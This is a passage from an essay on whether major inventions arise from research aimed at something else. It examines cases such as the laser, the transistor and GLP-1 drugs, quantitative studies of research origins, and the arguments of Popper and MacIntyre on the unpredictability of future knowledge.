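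At 0.8 pounds, the turbojet was still lighter than a piston engine of the same power, and the committee's figure of 15 pounds was about eighteen times too high for aircraft. The figure was already wrong when the committee reported, because von Ohain's engine had flown in secret more than nine months earlier. But the committee studied ships and recommended building gas turbines, so it is a poor example of experts dismissing the jet.

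### The laser

Rosenberg points out that the laser, like electricity, was a newly discovered phenomenon rather than an obvious substitute for something older. This makes it hard to choose a research programme to compare it with. Telephone transmission is a sensible choice because it was one of the fields that lasers changed most. Engineers there worked with wires, coaxial cables and microwave radio, and counted how many conversations a line could carry.

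Albert Einstein worked out the underlying physics, the theory of stimulated emission, in 1916. An atom that has absorbed energy can release it as light when light of the right frequency passes by, and the new light is in step with the old. If more atoms are in the high-energy state than in the low one, a weak beam grows stronger as it travels through them.

Charles Townes came to the laser through microwaves. He had worked on radar at Bell Labs, AT&T's research arm, before moving to Columbia University, where he used microwaves to study molecules. He wanted shorter wavelengths than electronic tubes could generate. Two eminent colleagues, Isidor Rabi and Polykarp Kusch, urged him to stop because they were sure his approach would not work. In 1954 his group amplified microwaves by stimulated emission in ammonia. Four years later he and Arthur Schawlow of Bell Labs explained how to do the same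 with light, and in 1960 Theodore Maiman built the first laser.

According to Townes, Bell's patent department at first refused to patent the laser because light waves had never been important to communications. This was an almost pure insider forecast, since the lawyers assumed that light would never matter to the telephone business because it never had. The first transatlantic fibre-optic cable, which carried laser light, opened in 1988 with room for 40,000 conversations, compared with 138 on the best cable of 1966.

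The lawyers, however, were judging the device's use, not whether anyone could build it. Instead of relying on the past importance of light, they could have used the telephone engineers' own measure, which favoured light because higher frequencies have room for more conversations. The spectrum of light is about 1,000 times wider than that of radio. Someone who simply extended the move from wires to microwaves might have guessed that light would come next.

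The laser was orthogonal to work on telephone cables. Improving copper cables would not have produced it, and Townes had a different purpose and measured success differently. It is less clear whether the people were different, because Townes had worked at Bell Labs and Schawlow still did. The laser was not orthogonal to microwave physics, where moving from microwaves to light was an obvious next problem, much as adding more planets to his model had been for Newton.

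### GLP-1 drugs

Most earlier drugs for obesity suppressed appetite by acting on chemical signals in the brain. Among these, fenfluramine left the market in 1997 because it damaged heart valves, and sibutramine followed in 2010 because it increased the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

The drugs that succeeded them came from research on blood sugar. In the 1960s physiologists found that glucose raises insulin more when people swallow it than when they receive it through a vein, which suggested that the gut sends a signal to the pancreas. In the 1980s several groups identified one such signal, a hormone called glucagon-like peptide-1 (GLP-1). It prompts the pancreas to release insulin mainly when blood sugar is high, so researchers saw early on that it might treat diabetes, but the body breaks it down within minutes.

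One solution came from the venom of the Gila monster, a lizard. Other researchers had noticed that some venoms affect the pancreas, and John Eng, an endocrinologist at the US Department of Veterans Affairs, was searching venoms for new hormones when he ordered it from a catalogue. Tideloop's *Random Walk Research*, a collection of 51 discoveries that arose somewhere other than where the money went, counts the order among its acts of randomness, though Eng had a reason to order it. In 1992 he reported that the venom contains a substance that acts like GLP-1 but lasts for hours. A synthetic copy, exenatide, became the first drug of this class in 2005, as a treatment for diabetes.

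The venom also played a smaller part in the development of the current drugs than its fame suggests. Liraglutide and semaglutide are altered forms of the human hormone. Chemists at the Danish company Novo Nordisk attached a fatty acid that makes the molecule bind to a protein in the blood, which protects it from breakdown. Exenatide helped to show that a long-acting drug could work, but Novo Nordisk did not need the venom to make its own.

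Insiders misjudged GLP-1 drugs. Jeffrey Flier, who took part in an early GLP-1 project, has recalled that Pfizer abandoned it around 1990 because the company doubted that an injected diabetes drug other than insulin would sell. Pfizer was already working with the hormone, so its managers' mistake was about what patients would accept rather than ignorance of a distant field.

The effect on weight emerged gradually. In 1996 researchers reported that rats ate less when GLP-1 was injected into their brains. Patients who later took the drugs for diabetes lost weight. American regulators approved liraglutide for obesity in 2014 and semaglutide in 2021.

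This was an orthogonal breakthrough for the makers of earlier obesity drugs, because it came from people who were studying the gut and measuring blood sugar. Developing a safer version of fenfluramine would not have led to it. It was nearly the opposite for diabetes researchers, who had expected to find a gut hormone, found it, saw how it could be used and spent two decades making it last longer.

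### The transistor

A vacuum tube amplifies a signal by heating a piece of metal until it gives off electrons, then using a small voltage to control how many of them cross a vacuum. The heater wastes power and eventually burns out. Engineers could make tubes smaller and more reliable, but even a perfect tube would have needed a heater and a vacuum.

Bell Labs looked for an alternative to the vacuum tube. Mervin Kelly had run its tube development before he became director of research in 1936, so he knew the faults of tubes well. William Shockley, whom he had hired, later recalled Kelly telling him that telephone exchanges would one day need electronic switches instead of mechanical ones. After the Second World War, Kelly set up a group to study solids, with Shockley as one of its leaders.

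Shockley first tried to control the current in a piece of semiconductor with an external electric field, but this failed. John Bardeen suggested that electrons trapped at the surface were shielding the interior, and he and Walter Brattain began experiments to test this. In December 1947 they obtained amplification from two gold contacts pressed against a piece of germanium. Shockley then designed the junction transistor, which works inside the crystal rather than at its surface. Works in Progress emphasises how the group repeatedly revised its theory to explain its results and used each revision to make the next device.

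By the four questions, the transistor was orthogonal to vacuum-tube improvement. It served the same purpose but drew on the quantum theory of solids, which nobody needed to make a better tube. Its inventors worked for a company that used huge numbers of tubes, although improving them was not their job. They shared the tube engineers' interest in amplification and reliability, but what they came to measure each day was the behaviour of electrons in crystals.

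The origin claim is therefore true of the transistor, but the forecasting claim is false. Kelly came from the vacuum-tube programme, saw that it was approaching a limit and picked roughly the right field to search for a replacement. If Shockley's memory was accurate, this is also a clearer case of a presumptive anomaly than the turbojet, because Kelly was worrying about telephone exchanges that nobody had yet built. William Crookes, the chemist who anticipated isotopes, had only a vague idea of what was coming, whereas Kelly knew roughly where to look and had a budget.

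However, he could not have specified the device or the date, and his group found a working design while investigating why another one had failed. He also depended on knowledge that others had produced for their own reasons. As Works in Progress observes, Bell Labs would never have created a semiconductor group if physicists had not already identified semiconductors as a kind of material. By 1945 it was reasonable to ask a group of physicists for a replacement for the vacuum tube, but in 1900 the request would have been useless because the tube itself did not exist until 1904.

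### The uses that inventors miss

Rosenberg is mostly interested in another kind of failure. He argues that even after an invention works, the people who know it best often fail to foresee its uses. Because this failure comes after the invention, it has nothing to do with whether the invention was orthogonal.

Guglielmo Marconi expected radio to carry private messages between two points that wires could not connect, such as a ship and the shore, and he expected his customers to be steamship companies, newspapers and navies. When someone proposed public broadcasting, a future leader of the industry could think of only one regular use for it, Sunday sermons. Computers were also underestimated, and the prevailing view before 1950 was that a few would satisfy the whole world. As late as 1956 the computer pioneer Howard Aiken said it would be the most amazing coincidence he had ever encountered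 if the same basic logic suited both differential equations and department-store bills.

Rosenberg gives several reasons for such mistakes. One is that new technologies start out very primitive. ENIAC, the first electronic digital computer, had 18,000 vacuum tubes and was more than 100 feet long. Thomas Watson, the president of IBM, saw no large market for computers, and Rosenberg thinks he was not far wrong about computers of that kind. But Watson did not foresee how much smaller, cheaper and more reliable they would become. In the surveys Rosenberg cites, about 80% of research spending went into improving products that already existed.

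People also tend to think of a new technology as a supplement to the old one. In the 1830s and 1840s they expected railways to feed the canals in places where the ground was unsuitable for more canals. In 1915 the chief engineer of the New York Telephone Company described the wireless telephone as an extension of the wired system for places that wires could not reach. A narrow original purpose also limits what people expect of a technology. The first steam engines pumped water out of mines, and for a long time people regarded the steam engine as only a pump.

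Rosenberg acknowledges that his evidence is anecdotal, though he deliberately chose many of the century's most important innovations. X-rays are an exception he does not discuss. Röntgen's photograph of a hand made their medical use obvious, and doctors were using them within weeks of his announcement. They could do so because the first version was already good enough to show a broken bone and needed little besides a photographic plate.

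Other people at the time saw some of the missed uses. David Sarnoff, a Russian immigrant with little formal education, imagined radio bringing music and news into every household, and made it happen as the head of RCA. He was thinking about what people would want to listen to, which did not require knowing more physics than Marconi.

Imagination would have been less help to the patent lawyers at Bell. A laser is of little use for telephone calls without a good optical fibre to carry its light, so to see the laser's value to the company, they would have had to forecast the invention of such a fibre too. Fibres existed in the early 1960s, but not in a form that could transmit calls. Even in 1981, an otherwise excellent book on the telecommunications industry did not discuss them.

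## How often advances come from research aimed at something else

Writers choose famous inventions as examples because they are surprising, so these examples cannot show how often breakthroughs come from unrelated work. If only 50 of 1,000 major inventions were orthogonal to earlier work that served the same need, a writer looking for surprising cases could still fill a book with those 50.

Some people who collect such examples also have something to gain. The historian David Edgerton argues that academics who want funding without conditions have overstated how many inventions come from academic research. *For the love of frontier research* uses a favourite example, the electric lamp, to argue for more research without immediate applications, because the bulb would have been impossible without Michael Faraday's experiments and James Clerk Maxwell's equations. That may well be true of the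 lamp, but it doesn't show how many other inventions depended on such research. Edgerton's objection does not show that the true share is small, since interested parties can be right, but it is a reason to count inventions chosen by some rule other than how surprising they are.

Researchers have made several such counts since the 1960s, but most counted undirected research, meaning research done without a practical application in view, rather than orthogonal breakthroughs. Roy Plunkett found Teflon while looking for a refrigerant, so his research was directed, but it was orthogonal to the uranium project that later needed the material. A chemist who studied rubber out of curiosity in the 1830s might have brought vulcanisation closer, and that work would have been undirected but not orthogonal. The share of undirected research can therefore be higher or lower than the share of orthogonal breakthroughs.

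### Project Hindsight

The US Department of Defense spent about $10 billion on research in science and technology between 1945 and 1963, and by the mid-1960s administrators were asking what the money had achieved. *Project HINDSIGHT* (1969), from the Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, describes how teams of experienced scientists and engineers examined 20 pieces of military equipment, including the Polaris and Minuteman missiles, a howitzer, two sea mines and a cargo aircraft, for science and technology that earlier equipment of the same kind had not used. Starting with the equipment's engineers, they traced each advance from source to source until they reached whoever first had the idea. They counted each step as an "event", lasting from the conception of an idea to the first demonstration that it was feasible.

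The teams documented 710 events. In 1967 Chalmers Sherwin, who supervised the project, and Raymond Isenson, who directed it, reported that 9% of the events were scientific and the rest technological. Undirected science accounted for 0.3%, or about two events. According to the final report, 61% of the events were aimed at the needs of a specific system, and over 85% of the technological events happened after a group working on an application had defined the problem. Most of the people who improved American weapons therefore seem to have known what sort of problem they were solving.

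This evidence against the origin claim is weaker than it looks, because the teams considered only contributions made after the Second World War. They also found that directed basic research took about nine years to reach a weapon, while some undirected research took 20 years or more. Development of the Hound Dog, an air-launched missile, began in 1956. The team could count directed research from 1947, which would have been ready by then, but not undirected research from 1936 that took 20 years to be used, however important it was. The same rule excluded some engineering, such as the pre-1945 torpedo technology that the launch tubes of the first Polaris missile mainly relied on.

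Isenson did not think his figures showed that fundamental research was useless. He wrote that people who wanted a smaller and tougher amplifier, but knew nothing of wave mechanics or the theory of electrons in solids, would have been unlikely to invent the transistor. Transistor technology was one of four areas of science that an especially large number of the systems relied on. Most of the research in those areas was independent of any particular weapon, although the people guiding it knew the weapon designers' problems well.

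Counting events also gives a transistor the same weight as a slightly better bearing. The final report describes an improved weapon as the combined result of 100, 200 or 300 advances, each fairly modest on its own. If a missile needs one orthogonal breakthrough and 199 ordinary improvements, the breakthrough makes up 0.5% of its events, even though the missile could not exist without it. Orthogonal breakthroughs could therefore be a tiny share of events even if a large share of weapons depended on them.

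Hindsight also found that insiders misjudged work close to their own. A significant number of important scientific contributions came from people who were not the recognised experts of the time. In a sample the teams examined, the contributors' peers had usually known about the work but disagreed sharply about its merit, and the contributors broke away and found new funding. In at least three other cases, including the Lance missile, development began after someone gave an assurance that the necessary knowledge already existed. The dates of the events show that it did not, and about 41% of Lance's events came after development had started. The final report blames engineers who extrapolated too optimistically from experience, which can happen without any surprise from a distant field.

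### TRACES and the length of the window

The National Science Foundation, which funds much of the undirected research in the United States, responded by commissioning its own study. The Illinois Institute of Technology's research institute published it in 1968 as *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science*, or TRACES. The study traced five innovations back about half a century: the video tape recorder, the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope, magnetic ferrites (ceramics used in electronics) and matrix isolation, a way of trapping reactive molecules in a frozen gas. Of the 341 key events it identified, about 70% were "non-mission" research, which is close to undirected research, 20% were mission-oriented research and 10% were development.

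The result is nearly the opposite of Hindsight's, and the longer window explains much of the difference. In TRACES, non-mission research peaked between 20 and 30 years before the innovation, and about 90% of it was complete ten years before. Of the 341 events, roughly 239 (70%) were non-mission research. A window covering only the last ten years would have kept about 24 of these. Even if it had kept all 102 other events, the non-mission share would have fallen to 19%.

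But 19% is still more than sixty times Hindsight's 0.3%, and it is a minimum, because a short window would also have excluded some of the other 102 events. Part of the remaining gap must come from what the researchers chose to count. Hindsight's teams recorded only what was new since the previous weapon, so they did not count a principle that both generations used. They also applied "undirected" narrowly, mostly to small university projects that did not clearly belong to a larger programme run by an agency with a practical mission. And two of the five TRACES innovations, the electron microscope and matrix isolation, are research tools, which are likely to owe more to science than a howitzer does. Each sponsor got a result that favoured its own kind of spending, so Edgerton's suspicion should apply to both.

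A longer window is better for deciding what to credit, but not necessarily for testing whether insiders could have seen an invention coming. Maxwell did not have radar in mind when he published his equations in the 1860s, but by 1945 they were in engineering textbooks and any radar designer could use them. Hindsight's final report concluded that undirected research reached weapons mainly in this way, through university courses and handbooks. Once insiders have learned the results of such research, they can use them in their forecasts. The forecasting claim therefore has to be tested on cases in which the missing knowledge was still outside the programme when its members made their forecasts, and neither Hindsight nor TRACES counted those.

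### The origins of medical advances

In 1976 the physicians Julius Comroe and Robert Dripps published a similar count for medicine. They chose ten major advances in treating heart and lung disease and looked for the research behind them, which according to *Necessary, but Not Sufficient* came to 2,500 publications. They judged that 41% of the articles essential to the advances reported research that was not clinically oriented when it was done, and that 62% of the key articles came from basic research, meaning research into how the body or a treatment works.

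People who want more money for basic research tend to quote the 62% of articles that were basic research, but the 41% that lacked a clinical aim is closer to the origin claim, because it concerns what the researchers were aiming at. At least 21% of the articles must therefore have been both basic and clinically oriented. For example, a physiologist who studies how the heart keeps time in order to treat irregular heartbeats is doing basic research, but a resulting treatment would not have come from research aimed at something else.

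Both figures depend on Comroe and Dripps's judgement of which articles were essential and what their authors were aiming for. Smith (1987), in *Comroe and Dripps revisited*, criticised the study as unscientific and called for bigger and better ones. Grant, Green and Mason (2003), in *From Bedside to Bench*, tried to repeat the study for the intensive care of newborn babies. They could not apply the method consistently from its published description, and concluded that the original study was "not repeatable, reliable or valid".

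A study quoted in *Is the use of sentient animals in basic research justifiable?* used a different method. It identified the five most important advances in the field from a survey of expert opinion, then used citation databases to find the research underlying them. With a time lag of about 17 years, between 2% and 21% of that research was basic. The quoted passage compares this with a study of clinical guidelines that found 8%.

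Grant and colleagues warned against reading too much into their result. One reason for caution is that it looks back only 17 years, which does not reach the period when non-mission research was most common in TRACES. *Necessary, but Not Sufficient* gives two recent examples of drugs with much older origins. The cancer drug ipilimumab drew mainly on 433 publications over 46 years, and ivacaftor, for cystic fibrosis, on 355 over 47 years. A 17-year window would miss more than half of either period. The criticism of Comroe and Dripps is convincing, but the replacement figures are not a reliable estimate of the true share.

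All these studies start from successes and look backwards, whereas a funder needs to know how often research leads to a success. *Evolution and Translation of Research Findings* describes a count that started from the research, using 101 articles published from 1979 to 1983 in leading basic science journals, whose authors clearly promised a major medical application. By 2003, 27 of the technologies had reached a published randomised trial and 19 had produced a positive result in at least one. Five were in licensed use and one was in wide use. Most basic research may therefore not lead to a medical advance, even if most medical advances depend on it. However, the count followed only the promised uses, so an article whose promised treatment failed but which made somebody else's possible would count as a failure.

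### Where grant-funded research ends up

Vannevar Bush, who had kept the piston-engine makers out of the American jet group, was the best-known opponent of planning in medical research. In *Science, the Endless Frontier* (1945), he wrote that medical discoveries had often come from "remote and unexpected sources". Senator Harley Kilgore wanted public research to serve specific social and economic goals instead. Both sides had to argue largely from examples, partly because the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of medical research, did not label its grants in a standard way until 2008.

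Aslan, Yaqub and colleagues (2024), in *Unexpectedness in medical research*, used these labels to compare what grants were for with what they produced. The labels cover diseases, conditions and areas of research, but the NIH gives them only to grants. The team therefore trained a program on the texts and labels of grants and used it to label the resulting publications. Their data contained 90,962 grants and about 1.25 million pairs of a grant and a publication it supported. They called a label "unexpected" if the publication had it and the grant did not.

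In 70% of the pairs, the publication had at least one unexpected category. Merging similar categories, such as "tobacco" and "tobacco smoke and health", reduced the figure to 58%. Allowing for the program's errors lowered the two figures only to 66% and 55%.

These numbers support Bush less strongly than they seem to, because the test for an unexpected result is easy to pass. Grants had about six categories on average, and a publication counted as unexpected if it had just one category that its grant lacked. A study of a diabetes drug that also reported its effect on the kidneys could qualify. Only 13% of publications, or 11% after merging, had no category in common with their grant, which is a better estimate of how often research ends up in an entirely different area. Aslan and colleagues also point out that a category missing from the grant may not have surprised the researchers or anyone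 else in the field.

Few of these publications can have been breakthroughs, although the results hardly changed when the team looked only at the most-cited 10%, 5% or 1%. An unexpected topic is also different from an orthogonal origin. A paper on weight loss from a diabetes grant may, like the GLP-1 drugs, be orthogonal only to earlier work on obesity. Comparing the paper with its own grant cannot show this, because the comparison leaves out the research programme that might benefit.

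The share of a field's research output that ends up in other fields can also differ greatly from the share of a field's knowledge that comes from outside it. Suppose grants for disease A produce 900 papers, grants for disease B produce 100, and 10% of each group turn out to be about the other disease. A's grants then produce 90 papers on B, as many as B's own grants do, so half the papers on B come from research aimed at A. A small field may therefore get much of its knowledge from research aimed at something else, even when most research stays on target. Aslan and colleagues mention a 2019 estimate that over half of the private patents resulting from NIH funding were outside the original disease area, but this too measures where the output of grants ends up.

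The NIH sometimes invites proposals on a narrowly defined subject. Publications from these grants were about four percentage points more likely to have an unexpected category than those from other grants, after adjustment for grant size and several other factors. Perhaps a call for proposals on one disease attracts people who usually study another. Grants for specific diseases, however, led to publications with a slightly smaller share of unexpected categories. All these effects are small, and the data do not establish their causes. But they do not support the idea that funders must choose between aiming at a target and learning about something else.

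### Improbable combinations

Shi and Evans (2019), in *Science and Technology Advance through Surprise*, looked for unexpected research, regardless of what its grant was for. They treated each of 19.9 million biomedical papers, about 541,000 physics papers and 6.5 million American patents as a combination of subject terms. They estimated from earlier years which terms tend to appear together, and from this calculated how improbable each new combination was.

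The model assigns each term i a probability θ_id of belonging to each of several hidden themes d. The novelty of a combination is

novelty = −log Σ_d Π_i θ_id.

For each theme, one multiplies the probabilities of all the terms in the combination, then adds the products across themes. Novelty is the negative natural logarithm of this sum, so a smaller sum means greater novelty. With two themes and two terms, if each term belongs to the first theme with probability 0.9 and to the second with probability 0.1, the sum is 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82 and the novelty is about 0.2. If the second term's probabilities are reversed, the sum is 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18 and the novelty is about 1.7.

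Ordinary research was very predictable. Using a similar formula that also accounted for how often people used each term, the model could pick a real combination from the following year over a random one 98% of the time in biomedicine, 97% in physics and 95% for patents. Most researchers stay close to what they and their colleagues have already done, as Dosi's account of technological trajectories would suggest.

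Improbable papers, however, were more likely to become influential. Shi and Evans defined a hit as a paper among the most-cited 10% of its year. Biomedical papers with the most novel combinations of subject terms were twice as likely as random papers to be hits, and those that cited the most unusual combinations of journals were four times as likely. Papers that were extreme in both respects were about five times as likely, so nearly half of them were hits.

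Shi and Evans then looked at the researchers' backgrounds. The best predictor of a biomedical hit was the distance between the authors' previous fields and the journal in which they published. Papers with the greatest distance were 3.5 times as likely as random papers to be hits. Varied careers and mixed teams also predicted hits, but less well. This is the strongest statistical support here for the idea that breakthroughs come from outsiders. Shi and Evans even write that most breakthroughs occur when researchers solve a problem in a field distant from their own.

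A group of papers with a high success rate may still not produce most advances, because the group may be small. If the most novel 1% of papers have a 50% chance of being hits, their hits make up 0.5% of all papers. Hits are defined as 10% of all papers, so this group accounts for one hit in 20. The data also omit attempts that were never published. Outsiders may need unusually good results to get into an unfamiliar field's journals, which would make those who succeed look more gifted than outsiders in general.

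More importantly, the result about outsiders did not hold for patents, where the distance between inventors' backgrounds and the field they entered had no significant effect. Shi and Evans suggest that inventors cross boundaries so often that doing so is no longer a sign of an exceptional result. The most novel patents were still twice as likely as random ones to be hits. The paper is therefore evidence that major inventions tend to come from unusual combinations of knowledge, but not that they tend to come from outsiders.

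*Atypical combinations and scientific impact* (2013), which covers 17.9 million papers, found that the papers with the greatest impact mostly combine earlier work in exceptionally conventional ways, but add a few unusual combinations. Such papers were twice as likely as others to be highly cited. The GLP-1 drugs fit this pattern, since research on lizard venom added one useful idea to decades of ordinary hormone research.

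Organised research can also produce such combinations on purpose. *Inventing modern invention* (2024), a study of the American innovation system, found that industrial research laboratories produced a disproportionate number of inventions that relied on radically new combinations of technologies. Bell Labs was not exceptional in this respect. A company that employs physicists, chemists and engineers in the same building makes it easier for several research programmes to draw on one another, and it may have hired them partly to produce some of these unusual combinations.

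### Lists of major inventions

Counts of papers and patents draw on large samples, but the origin claim is about major inventions, and few papers or patents have much to do with those. *Three centuries of technological innovation* (Okie, Brown and colleagues, 2026) compiles data on more than 400 major inventions from 1690 to 1990, in seven categories ranging from agriculture to armaments. Single inventors received credit for the vast majority. Cities, specialised institutions and rural areas were all centres of invention. In most categories the rate of invention peaked in the 1800s, but it kept rising in institutions and in medical and communication technologies.

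Okie and colleagues conclude that creative individuals in particular surroundings find new solutions to specific practical problems. This counts against the idea that inventions are mostly by-products of curiosity. But an invention with a practical purpose can still be an orthogonal breakthrough, as the electric lamp was, and an individual inventor is not necessarily an outsider.

*Predictable serendipity* covers more than 750 major scientific discoveries, including every one that won a Nobel prize, and credits new tools with many that people usually attribute to luck. X-rays are an example. Better vacuum tubes made their discovery likely, but it was still orthogonal to surgeons' work.

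In 2026, Ashouri and colleagues published a measure of paradigm-shifting discoveries that can pick out exceptional patents from a large collection. It scores each patent on its impact, its novelty and its break with the past. The patent on the polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA that became a foundation of modern biotechnology, is exceptional in its impact and its break with the past but less so in its novelty. None of the scores depends on what the inventor was trying to do, so planned and orthogonal discoveries can both have a high combined score.

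A list like Okie and colleagues' would be a good starting point for a direct test. Their published data describe the inventors and their surroundings, so for each invention a historian would have to name the programme that already served the same need and answer the four questions about purpose, knowledge, people and measure. This would be slow for 400 inventions, but a random sample of 100 would be enough for a rough answer. If 30 of the 100 were orthogonal, the share for the whole list would probably be between 22% and 38%.

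## The logical argument that future knowledge cannot be predicted

Counting inventions can show how often breakthroughs surprised people, but not whether anyone could have forecast them better. The philosopher Karl Popper thought logic could settle that question. If he was right, the share of major inventions that are orthogonal hardly matters, because nobody could have forecast any of them.

Popper was attacking historicism, his name for theories that claim to find laws of history and to predict its course from them. He had worked out his main criticisms by 1935, but believed at first that they showed only that historicism was a poor method. In the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) he announced a refutation in five steps, which McDonough (2021), in *Popper’s Argument against Spengler’s “Historicism”*, examines one by one:

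1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict the future growth of scientific knowledge by rational or scientific methods.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. Therefore no theory of history can do what theoretical physics does.
5. Therefore historicism has an impossible aim.

McDonough's example is Thomas Malthus, who predicted mass starvation because he could not know what later generations would learn about growing food. In a passage quoted by the blogger naimisha_forest in *Can we predict the future course of history?*, Popper accepts that economists can predict what will happen under given conditions, and rules out social prediction only to the extent that new knowledge affects the outcome.

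The argument applies fully to inventions, because an invention is itself new knowledge. Step 2 would therefore be enough to establish both the forecasting claim and the planning claim, even if one rejects Popper's views on history.

### Knowing today what we will know tomorrow

Popper found step 2 convincing in itself, because people cannot anticipate today what they will know only tomorrow, but he admitted that this reasoning was not a proof. naimisha_forest explains that if someone in 1957 had clearly understood how the internet would work, that understanding would have been part of the knowledge of 1957.

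Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that Popper has merely defined future knowledge as whatever people do not know yet. A professor could equally tell his students that they will get some exam questions wrong because nobody can know answers they don't know. That reason is true, but it does not show that the exam contains any questions the students can't answer. Likewise, Popper's definition does not show how much of tomorrow's knowledge is out of reach today. The essay accepts that a great deal probably is, but on the evidence of history rather than logic.

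A more careful version of Popper's reasoning does work, within limits. Suppose a chemist is certain that a colleague will discover tomorrow that a compound cures malaria. People can only discover what is true, so the chemist must already be certain that the compound cures malaria, and the discovery will not be news to him. But suppose he thinks the discovery merely has a 30% chance of happening. If p is the statement that the compound works, consistency then requires only that

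P(p) ≥ P(someone discovers p).

He must give the compound at least a 30% chance of working, which he can do without knowing whether it works. A 30% chance may be enough to justify paying for the trial.

People can also predict that a question will have an answer without knowing the answer. Before a census, everyone knows that officials will soon have a figure for the population, but not what it will be. A learning curve is a similar forecast, because it estimates how far costs will fall without identifying the improvements that will lower them. Farnam Street's *The Central Mistake of Historicism* quotes Popper's fair warning that such trends last only as long as the conditions behind them. Forecasts based on these trends are therefore conditional, but they still count as forecasts.

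### Predicting one's own results

Popper also claimed to have a formal proof, published in *The Open Universe* (1982), that no scientific predictor, human or machine, can use scientific methods to predict its own future results.

Suppose a computer is due to finish a long calculation on Friday, and someone asks it on Monday what the result will be. Some calculations have shortcuts, but in general the computer has to do the calculation to find out. If it finishes on Monday, it has produced Friday's result early rather than predicted it. It could instead try to simulate itself, but a complete simulation would have to include the computer running the simulation, which would include another simulation, and so on.

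Takács's *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will* describes a second obstacle. A superintelligent predictor must say which of two bulbs on a box, one red and one blue, will light at noon. It records its prediction at 11:59 by pressing a button, and a simple circuit in the box then lights the other bulb. The prediction is wrong even though the world is deterministic and the predictor knew from the start every law of physics and exactly how the box works.

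Takács discusses three conditions that the philosophers Rummens and Cuypers identify for this failure. The predictor must be part of the same physical world as the box, its prediction must reach the box, and the box must act against the prediction. Takács replies that they overlook self-prediction. Once a prediction affects the thing predicted, the two form a single system, and the predictor is in effect predicting itself. She sides with those who trace the difficulty to logic, in particular to Alan Turing's proof that no program can determine, for every program, whether that program will eventually stop. Svozil (2007) also derives limits on prediction from problems that no computer can solve.

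These results are sound, but they are a poor guide to inventions. The box defeats the predictor because someone designed it to, whereas whether a jet engine runs does not depend on what anyone has forecast. Announcing a forecast may speed up an invention by encouraging people to work on it, but it does not change which designs work. A proof that no predictor can get everything right also leaves open how much one can get right, since the proof would hold even if the predictor failed only on boxes like this one.

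The limit on predicting oneself also does not prevent one group from predicting what another will discover. By September 1939 Hans von Ohain's colleagues knew that a jet aircraft could fly, and they could have predicted that American engineers would find this out. Popper extended his argument to whole societies, and there is no better-informed group outside humanity to predict what humanity will discover. But most forecasters work for a company or a government, and somebody elsewhere already knows much of what will be new to their employer.

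A forecaster can also get ahead of other people by working faster. Lohse (2024), in *Social Emergence and Unpredictability*, discusses the economist Thomas Schelling's model in which households of two types move if too many of their neighbours, say more than 70%, are of the other type. Even with such tolerant households, the neighbourhoods become segregated. The only way to work out the pattern from the rules is to go through the moves, but a computer can do this much faster than real households could move. The philosopher Mark Bedau doubts that this is really prediction, because the computer has to go through every step. Lohse thinks it is, because the computer produces the answer before the event. By the same standard, someone who could solve a research problem faster than the researchers working on it could predict their result by reaching it first. This matters for any planner more capable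 than the researchers. Popper could correctly reply that this person would have made the discovery, but everyone else would still have had a correct forecast.

### Inventing the wheel by predicting it

Alasdair MacIntyre's *After Virtue* (1981) gives a more vivid version of the argument. Someone in the Stone Age predicts that somebody will soon invent the wheel. A friend asks what a wheel is, and he describes the rim, the spokes, the hub and the axle. In describing them he has invented the wheel himself, so nobody still needs to invent it.

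The North American Anglican's *Secular Stories Part 3* lists conceptual innovation as the first of MacIntyre's four sources of unpredictability in human affairs. The others are that people cannot predict all their own decisions, that social life resembles a game between opponents, and that trivial accidents can have large effects. In a passage Ballor quotes in *Tempering predictions of progress*, MacIntyre concludes that the idea of predicting a radically new concept is incoherent, because the prediction would have to spell out the concept.

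The wheel example makes the argument look stronger than it is, because describing a wheel almost explains how to make one. We can describe what most inventions would do without knowing how to make them. The Adam Smith Institute's *Future Inventions* does this for several that its author would like to see, including trees that mature in a few years, a molecule that finds cancer cells and stops them growing, and a desalinator that needs little energy. Mises Wire points out that some people predicted television early in the twentieth century without knowing how to build a set. *Future Inventions* accepts Popper's argument, but adds that people direct research towards what they want, which gives forecasters some basis for prediction.

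MacIntyre's argument also applies only to radically new concepts. Ballor notes that Bill Gates's forecasts of speech recognition, handwriting recognition and touch screens mostly fall outside it, because they combined concepts that people already had. The turbojet also combined existing concepts, since engineers had long been familiar with compressors and turbines. Even the improbable combinations that Shi and Evans looked for consist of existing terms, so anyone can write one down before someone tries it. X-rays are the clearest example of MacIntyre's argument among the five inventions examined earlier, because nobody before 1895 had a concept of rays that could photograph bones.

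Even a new concept can arrive well before the discovery that confirms it. In 1920 the physicist Ernest Rutherford suggested that atomic nuclei might contain an uncharged particle with about the mass of a proton. James Chadwick, who worked in Rutherford's laboratory, found the neutron in 1932. By MacIntyre's reasoning, Rutherford made the conceptual innovation in 1920 rather than predicting it. But physicists still had to find out whether the particle existed, and twelve years' notice would have been useful to anyone funding them.

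MacIntyre argued in *Predictability and Explanation in the Social Sciences* (1972) that social scientists could never produce scientific explanations, because these require a kind of predictability that social life lacks. Morrison (1972), in *Do Social Events Defy Scientific Prediction?*, replied that this would make any social science impossible. MacIntyre later took a more moderate position in *After Virtue*. According to the outline in Dallas Baptist University's *After Virtue, 3rd edition*, he accepts that statistical regularities make some of human life predictable, and insists only that being able to explain an event afterwards does not mean that anyone could have predicted it.

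### Questions that nobody can ask yet

The philosopher Nicholas Rescher argued that forecasters do not know many of the questions future scientists will ask, let alone the answers. Discoveries bring new concepts, which let people ask questions that nobody could have asked before. An ancient swordsmith could not have wondered whether his sword conducted electricity. Isaac Newton could not have predicted the findings of quantum theory, because he could not have stated the problems those findings solved.

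This argument is stronger for longer-range forecasts. Nobody in 1900 could have asked for a replacement for the vacuum tube. It is also stronger for science than for invention, because practical needs often exist long before the concepts that meet them. Surgeons in 1850 knew nothing of X-rays, but they could have asked for a way to find a bullet without cutting the patient open. But some needs are also new, such as the wartime need for gaskets that could resist uranium hexafluoride.

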